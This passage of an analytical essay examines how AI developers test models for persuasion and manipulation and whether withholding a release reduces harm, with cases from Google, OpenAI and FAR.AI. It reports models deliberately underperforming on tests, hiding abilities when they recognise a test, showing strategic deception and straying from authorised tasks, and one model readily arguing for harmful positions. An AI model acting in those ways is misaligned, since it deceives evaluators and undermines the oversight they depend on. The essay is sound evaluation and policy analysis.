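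The second case is closer to how people treat offers from strangers. But nobody knows whether the figure of 1.52, measured with a bonus of about a dollar, would be higher or lower for $10,000. A developer must also guess how many criminals would use the model, how many savers they would reach, and how quickly banks would react. Then it has to decide what counts as severe.

Comparing a model with information cards may also overstate the harm it adds. Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, and in that world human fraudsters phone people and talk to them for hours. An information card is a poor substitute for such a person. A model that beats the cards but not a trained salesman may add little harm beyond making fraud cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers and elite debaters, and a developer could similarly compare its model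 with salespeople.

Google has gone further in linking tests to harm for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases. Experts estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google DeepMind could treat fraud similarly by estimating what criminals now spend on finding victims, winning their trust, getting them to pay and hiding the money. A persuasive model would mainly make it cheaper to win victims' trust and get them to pay. The estimates would still involve guesswork, but other experts could dispute each one separately.

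Google DeepMind's manipulation tests provide more direct evidence than its hacking tests because they measure the effect on real people, although the stakes are tiny. The hacking tests count how many artificial challenges a model solves.

### What Google concluded about its own models

Google DeepMind used an earlier and much smaller version of this test before it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It recruited 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read cards. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative tactics it could use. The researchers compared Gemini 3 Pro with the cards and with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

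Both models beat the cards on most measures, with no statistically significant difference between them. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Google DeepMind reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level. It did not give the alert threshold as a number, so outsiders can't check how close the model came.

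FAR.AI's paper *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* disputes part of this. The odds ratio for flipped beliefs was more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the confidence intervals were so wide that the difference was not significant. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that the new model is more persuasive and the experiment was too small to prove it.

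A small experiment can't establish that two models are equally persuasive, but one doubled figure among several measures could still be chance. Google DeepMind's main conclusion depends on whether Gemini 3 Pro was clearly below the alert threshold, not on the comparison between the two models. The conclusion holds if the top of the confidence interval was also below the threshold, and publishing the threshold would let others check this.

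A larger test would not have been difficult. If the old model persuades 30% of people who disagree with it to switch sides, a developer needs only about 140 such people per model to have a good chance of detecting that a new model doubles the odds of switching.

The subject of the test also matters. Google DeepMind's November report describes petitions and donations, which were the measures in the policy experiment. Akbulut and colleagues published the much larger effects in finance the following March, when Gemini 3 Pro had been public for four months. Those effects might also have been below the alert threshold, but the original assessment seems to have left out finance, the subject in which the model later looked most persuasive.

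Google gave manipulation much more space a year later. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to the assessment against the manipulation level, compared with about five for CBRN weapons and two for cyberattacks. Google also had independent testers examine manipulation. The chapter on misuse safeguards has no section on manipulation, which suggests that Google did not find that Argon had reached the level, since its rules would then have required safeguards against manipulation.

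### Whether models agree to argue for harmful things

FAR.AI avoids having to measure effects on people by testing whether a model will try to persuade at all. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave models 600 statements to argue for. These ranged from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to conspiracy theories and calls to abduct people. Each model talked to another model that played a user with its own opinion. A third model read the conversation and judged whether the first had tried to persuade.

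The researchers give several reasons for this design. No ethics committee would let them try to persuade volunteers to become terrorists, and models that simulate users can't reliably show whether a real person would be convinced. For the most serious crimes, persuasion that fails on nearly everyone could still do great harm if it worked on a few people. It is therefore useful to know whether a model tries to persuade, and a computer can check this without volunteers.

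In August 2025, even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of the most harmful cases. Soon after Kowal and colleagues told Google about their results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme positions less often, by more than 50 percentage points.

When the team repeated the test in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for clearly harmful actions. But Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. A plainer version of the request lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate only to 75%. Google's smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, complied considerably less often.

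This result doesn't contradict Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the manipulation level, because the level concerns how well a model persuades and FAR.AI measured how readily it tries. The result is harder to reconcile with another part of Google DeepMind's assessment, in which outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies.

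The wording of the requests may explain the difference. According to FAR.AI, leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many will agree to persuade someone else to commit it. A test with tens of thousands of prompts can miss this if few of them ask for persuasion, so a developer needs a persuasion test as well as a general one. FAR.AI has published the code for its persuasion test, so any developer can run it.

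### What researchers can't do to volunteers

Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because it would be wrong to cause participants real harm. Better methods won't remove this limit, since the more severe the harm a threshold describes, the less closely an ethical experiment can imitate it.

Researchers can get somewhat closer to detecting the threshold when they can undo the damage, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did by correcting a model's false claims about conspiracy theories. A similar design could test other false beliefs. It wouldn't work for harms that a correction can't undo, such as losing a pension or breaking off contact with family on a chatbot's advice.

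The conversations were also short, at five exchanges, while Google's level allows for change over many interactions. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health, where people may talk to a chatbot every day for months. They list these as subjects for future work, along with voice, video and highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people.

Rare but severe harms could also go unnoticed, even in a study this large. If a model had a devastating effect on one person in a thousand, the study would include about ten such people, spread across nine experiments and three conditions. A developer worried about such cases would have to study vulnerable groups separately, with doctors present and a rule for stopping early. Some of those studies might never get approval.

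### Simulated users and models that recognise tests

Developers can avoid many of these limits by having a second model play the user. Simulated conversations are fast and cheap, and they put no real users at risk. Akbulut and colleagues ran them alongside the policy experiment, with simulated users who varied in knowledge and resistance. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, about twice the rate with real people. When it had only a hidden goal, the figure was 22.3%, about two and a half times the rate with real people. When it had instructions only to help the user decide, the figure was 1.9%.

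The simulations ranked the instructions in the same order as the real conversations did, so they could help identify which settings make a model more manipulative. They are much less useful for estimating how often real users would encounter manipulation. They also can't measure efficacy, because a model playing a saver has no savings and no beliefs that matter to it. OpenAI's old tests, in which GPT-4o played the victim of a con artist, had the same weakness.

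A more capable model might also realise that it is being tested and hold back, which would make a dangerous model look safe. In the finance experiment, for instance, it might notice that the funds it is promoting don't exist. Gemini 3 Pro did fairly poorly on Google DeepMind's tests of these abilities in 2025, passing 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without getting caught. Outside testers found it prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google DeepMind thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at avoiding detection.

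*AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, so a test score isn't always the best a model can do. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a subsection for CBRN weapons on deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested, but no corresponding subsection for manipulation.

Developers could compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in similar conversations with trusted testers who use it for their own purposes. They could also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the conversation as a test. Google DeepMind found the reasoning comprehensible in 99.98% of the Gemini 3 Pro conversations it checked, though comprehensible reasoning can still leave things out.

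A model that hides its persuasive ability during testing is probably a less urgent problem for misuse, because a model that holds back when a tester tells it to sell a fund might also hold back for a fraudster who gives it the same instructions. The danger is greater with a model that has its own aims, because it would have a reason to look weak in the test and persuade people later.

### Testing on a release schedule

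Money is not the main obstacle for a large company. Assuming each participant costs $10 in pay, bonuses and fees, a study of 10,000 people costs about $100,000, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. A small developer might find this harder to afford, especially if it had to repeat the study for every language and subject.

Time is a bigger problem, particularly for effects that build up slowly. Kalla's experiment on covert persuasion took eight weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues waited about ten months to see how much of the change in opinion had lasted. Google doesn't leave that long between models. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the newly announced Gemini 4 Carbon is apparently a large leap over Argon "only two weeks later", and he thinks the announcement largely invalidates his review of Argon's safety documents. Carbon was not yet publicly available,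 so Google still had some time to test it.

A developer could run long studies on its current model while it trains the next one. It would then need only a short experiment before release to check whether the new model is much more persuasive than the old one. This is a reasonable compromise if persuasive ability grows steadily. It would fail if the new model were no better in a ten-minute chat but much better at building trust over a month.

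Developers also keep changing models during and after testing. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, and the outside testers worked with an earlier version than the one it released. The company judged that the final version was not materially more capable. Later updates get the lighter check, which relies largely on general benchmarks. An update that made the model warmer and more trusted might not improve those scores, so it might not trigger a new manipulation test.

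A model's willingness to argue for harmful positions can change a great deal between versions. FAR.AI tested successive releases of Gemini Pro over about a year and found large swings in how often they did this, with no overall trend towards refusing. The rate can also vary with the settings of a single release. Gemini 3 Pro argued for clearly harmful positions about 90% of the time when set to do little reasoning before answering, but only about 25% of the time when set to do more. A developer that tested only the setting with more reasoning would have missed most of the harmful arguments.

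FAR.AI's test needs no human participants, so a developer could run it on every update and in every setting. It might well have revealed Gemini 3 Pro's lack of refusals before release. An experiment with people takes longer, so a developer would have to decide which updates justify one. Changes to memory, voice or personality seem good candidates, even when the model's coding and reasoning scores stay the same, because they affect how long people talk to the model and how much they trust it.

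## Whether holding back a model reduces the harm

When a developer finds before release that a model is dangerously persuasive, holding it back helps only if the people who would have misused it have no equally good alternative, or if somebody uses the time to prepare. OpenAI held back a text model in 2019 and a voice model in 2024 for such reasons. In 2025, a badly worded OpenAI document made it seem that the company was doing so again with deep research.

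### GPT-2's nine-month release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared from the full model: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. GPT-2 was primitive by today's standards, usually taking a few tries to produce a good passage and sometimes describing fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model but hoped that holding it back would limit who had one at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

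OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The 124-million version came out in February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing the model in stages left time between releases to study its risks and benefits. Researchers at Cornell tested how credible people found GPT-2's text, and a team at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Researchers at two other universities studied the model's biases and how to detect its text.

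OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts (an assumed figure), it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The nine months were useful for learning how weak this defence was, but OpenAI did not develop a good one in that time.

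OpenAI decided to publish the full model partly because of Cornell's results. On average, people rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI reasoned that the full model added little to what was already public. The last step added only 0.19 points, but the last two together added 0.84, so a developer that compares each model only with the one before it can miss the total increase.

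By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the delay helped, because the 774-million-parameter version had been public since August, wrote almost equally credible text, and had not led to any known wave of misuse. GPT-2 was probably not very useful to scammers and propagandists. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

The delay may have had more effect on other developers. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged releases. This is decent evidence that researchers can coordinate informally, at least when few customers are waiting for a release.

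The EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. The group warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. Publication of the partners' results partly addressed this criticism, but only months after the headlines.

A staged release also fails if somebody leaks the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only on its own servers in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days later, whereas serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

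### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The danger is impersonation more than skilled argument. A saver may ignore a stranger's advice about a fund but follow it if the caller sounds like her son. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced in March that the company would preview the model without releasing it widely, and mentioned the risks in an election year. Authorities in New Hampshire were already investigating robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice just before the state's primary (Fortune, 2024).

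OpenAI built the model in late 2022. In the summer of 2023 it began showing policymakers what the model could do, and it then gave a few partners access. The partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio to make it traceable and monitored how partners used the model. It also urged banks to stop using voice recognition as a security check, which would protect customers from voice cloning by any company's model.

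In June 2024, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* confirmed that the model was still not widely available. The technology site BGR reported that it was still unreleased more than a year after its announcement.

Nobody knows how many frauds OpenAI prevented by holding back its voice-cloning tool. Several startups already sold voice cloning when OpenAI made its announcement, so a determined fraudster had other options. But a tool from OpenAI would have reached far more people, including some who would never have looked for a specialist product.

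OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding back only custom voices. ChatGPT and the API still offered preset voices, recorded by professional actors OpenAI had hired, and the company limited GPT-4o to preset voices too. Partners could still use custom voices for good purposes. For example, doctors used one to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. A developer can't separate a model's persuasive ability from its other abilities as easily.

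### Deep research and OpenAI's correction

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on February 2, 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025), but did not offer it through the API. In its paper on the model, the company seemed to connect this decision to its research on persuasion, apparently fearing that customers could use the API to automate persuasion on a large scale.

OpenAI then corrected the paper. TechCrunch reported in an update that the company said it had worded the paper incorrectly and that its persuasion work was separate from the decision about the API. In the corrected system card, OpenAI still says it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, but the section on persuasion does not mention the API. The case is therefore not an example of a developer delaying access because of persuasion.

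OpenAI's *Changelog* dates API access to June 24, 2025, nearly five months after the launch in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* describes the API models as the same ones used in ChatGPT. The safety section of the API guide, OpenAI's *Deep research*, covers hidden instructions on web pages and leaks of private data, but not persuasion. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April. But according to the February system card, the company had added to its existing safeguards against political misuse by training the model to refuse political persuasion tasks and by increasing monitoring for influence operations and extremism.

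In February, OpenAI had judged the model ill-suited to mass campaigns, and the API prices also kept it that way. The larger version cost $10 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. One developer on OpenAI's forum reported using about a million of each for every question, which would cost about $50. A quiet first year would not show that the delay had prevented any harm, since the prices could also explain it.

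### The holds of 2026

On September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now. Digital Journal attributes the decision to safety concerns. Persuasion was probably not the main one, since the misuse safeguards in Google's report on Argon do not cover manipulation.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. By November 24, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed a version of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

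OpenAI's concern with GPT-2 and Voice Engine was misuse by outsiders, but with GPT-6.1 Astra the fault was in the model's own behavior. A delay is more useful in that case because OpenAI could keep working on the model until a version passed, without needing criminals or rival companies to cooperate. The same is true for a developer that finds its chatbot manipulating users unprompted. If the chatbot instead manipulates people very well when a fraudster asks it to, more training may still help, but the fraudster can use another tool in the meantime.

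### Marginal risk and the competitor clauses

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to the harm people could already do. Suppose fraudsters with existing chatbots would cheat 10,000 savers next year, and a new model would raise the number to 10,500. The marginal risk is 500 victims, even if fraudsters use the new model to cheat all 10,500.

Google's rules for approving a release take into account which models are already public. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of its own release "likely low". It may also recommend weaker security for a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

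Google uses two baselines. It compares a model's harm with a world without generative AI when deciding whether the model has reached the manipulation level, but it can use a world where rival chatbots are already available when deciding whether the model may be released. A future Gemini could therefore reach the manipulation level and still be cleared for release because a competitor's model was just as harmful.

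OpenAI has a stricter clause. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with a high or critical ability and without comparable protection. It must also meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

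The clause covers only the categories that OpenAI tracks, so it does not currently apply to persuasion. It would cover persuasion if OpenAI restored its persuasion threshold.

The case for such clauses is that a hold can do harm by sending people to a worse product. This argument is most convincing for ordinary users. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening is better off if its developer tests for flattery and emotional reliance. The argument is less convincing for fraudsters, who will look for the weakest safeguards whether or not the careful company releases its model. In their case, it supports only the weaker claim that a hold achieves little.

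### Each company can point to the next

If one developer can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a worse model that is already available, so can every other developer. Suppose three equally persuasive models refuse 90%, 80% and 50% of requests to write investment scams. The first two companies point to the third and lower their refusal rates to 55%. Each can say that fraudsters already had the 50% model and that its own safeguards are still better. But fraudsters now have three easy options instead of one, and if the third company later improves its model or goes out of business, the other two models are still easy to misuse.

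OpenAI's conditions would slow this decline in standards. The company would have to announce the change, and its standards could not fall below those of the least careful developer, though they could end up only slightly higher. Google lists rival models as one factor among several and does not promise to announce when they have affected a decision. It concedes that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. This is a good argument for common rules, such as the EU code, but it gives a company little reason to lower its standards first.

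The excuse that another company has an equally capable model is especially hard to check for persuasion. Google DeepMind's own test was inconclusive about whether Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than its predecessor, so a claim that two companies' models are equally manipulative would need much better evidence. Even if the models were equally persuasive, releasing one through a chatbot with 500 million users could do far more harm than releasing the other through a chatbot with 500,000.

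Open-weight models strengthen the sceptic's case. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. Neither analysis measured persuasion, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

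If the three-month gap applied to persuasion, a developer that held back a model no better than the best public ones would have about three months before anyone could download an equivalent and remove its safeguards. Holding back a model well ahead of its rivals would give the developer more time. A delay might also slow developers who are catching up, if they learn partly by studying the outputs of released models. In either case the time is short, and it mainly helps a developer or a bank that knows how to use it.

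### Measures narrower than delay

A developer can often target a particular harm without keeping a model from everyone.

| Measure | Harms it can reduce | Harms it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | All outside uses of the model, until release | Manipulation of the developer's own staff; misuse of rival models |
| Limited access | Fraud and propaganda by people who fail the vetting | Misuse by approved users; manipulation of staff |
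| Rate limits | Mass fraud and mass messaging | Flattery, dependence and carefully targeted fraud |
| Disclosure that the speaker is an AI | Impersonation and fake grassroots campaigns | Open persuasion; anyone who removes the notice |
| Monitoring | Repeated misuse that leaves a pattern | Text that people post elsewhere; open-weight models |
| Bans on covert political use | Campaigns by organisations that obey the rules or get caught | Investment fraud, flattery and dependence |

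Limiting access to approved users keeps some of a model's benefits. OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations it had approved. The same approach could let a health service use a very persuasive model to help people quit smoking. It works less well for a general chatbot, because the developer can't vet hundreds of millions of people. Approved customers may also change a model by training it on their own examples, as the Middlebury team did with GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of such fine-tuned models.

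Rate limits make large operations easier to detect. Suppose a fraud ring wants to talk to a million savers and each account can hold 50 conversations a day. The ring needs 200 accounts for 100 days, or 1,000 accounts for 20 days. Either is possible, but investigators then have more accounts to connect and more time to connect them. Rate limits don't protect a saver whose chatbot keeps praising her bad investment, because she will never reach the limit.

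Disclosure is worth requiring because people have a right to know what they are talking to. It would have helped the New Hampshire voters who thought they were hearing the president. But it does little to make honest-looking arguments less persuasive, since warnings had no detectable effect in the conspiracy-belief experiments. Criminals will also leave the notice out, so developers need watermarks or monitoring as well.

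Monitoring covers the widest range of misuse if it is fast enough. Under OpenAI's framework, monitoring counts as a safeguard if it can stop malicious users before they cause unacceptable harm. For fraud, this might mean noticing within days that many accounts are promoting the same fund. For a political campaign, it would mean acting before the vote. To address flattery, developers need to monitor the model's behavior rather than the users', and be able to withdraw a bad update quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

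Bans on covert political use have the advantage of still allowing other persuasion. A voter could ask a model for the best case for a wealth tax, but a party could not secretly run a thousand accounts posing as voters. However, a ban needs monitoring, because foreign propagandists will not obey it voluntarily.

None of these measures does much about a model that manipulates the developer's own employees, which calls for limits on internal use.

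### A three-month delay in figures

A rough calculation shows what a delay would have to achieve. In this example, a developer can release a new chatbot now or in three months, and its current chatbot stays available either way. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Assumed input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users of the new chatbot | 50 million |
| Extra benefit to each user, compared with the current chatbot | $4 a month |
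| Extra losses from everyday fraud | $100 million a month |
| Chance that the new chatbot leads to a $50 billion disaster | 0.1% over the three months |
| Share of the benefit that users get from a rival's model during a delay | 40% |
| Share of the harm that happens anyway through a rival's model | 40% |

Releasing the model immediately would give users $600 million in benefits over the three months. If the release were delayed, they would get 40% of those benefits elsewhere, so the delay would cost them $360 million.

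The expected harm from an immediate release is $350 million, with $300 million from everyday fraud and $50 million from the disaster (a 0.1% chance of $50 billion in harm). If 40% of that harm would happen even with a delay, the delay prevents $210 million. On these figures, the delay costs $150 million more than it saves.

If ordinary users and criminals switch to a rival at the same rate, the delay's costs and benefits shrink in proportion, so switching doesn't change whether the delay is worthwhile. If 90% of each group switch, the delay costs $60 million and prevents $35 million in harm, which is still a net loss. Even if no criminals switched, the delay would prevent $350 million in harm, slightly less than it costs. Switching alone would make the delay worthwhile only if ordinary users found at least 65% of the benefit elsewhere.

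Changing the assumed chance of a disaster reverses the result much more easily. If that chance is 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected harm rises to $800 million. The delay then prevents $480 million of that harm, which is $120 million more than the delay costs. The delay breaks even at a 0.6% chance. No existing persuasion test could distinguish 0.1% from 1%, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions from the same results.

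The calculation assumes that the developer does nothing useful during the three months. If it uses them to build safeguards that it could not have added after release, and these cut the harm by about 18% over the following year, the original delay breaks even even if the chance of disaster is no higher. This assumes that the harm would otherwise continue at the same rate and that 40% of the harm the safeguards stop would still happen through rivals. If the developer builds nothing, the delay may only postpone the disaster by three months.

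A narrower hold can do better. Suppose the developer releases the chatbot but withholds the API for three months. If 80% of the preventable harm depends on the API but only 30% of the benefit does, the hold prevents $168 million of harm and forgoes $108 million of benefit. The hold stops being worthwhile if fraudsters can do about half of the preventable harm through the chatbot.
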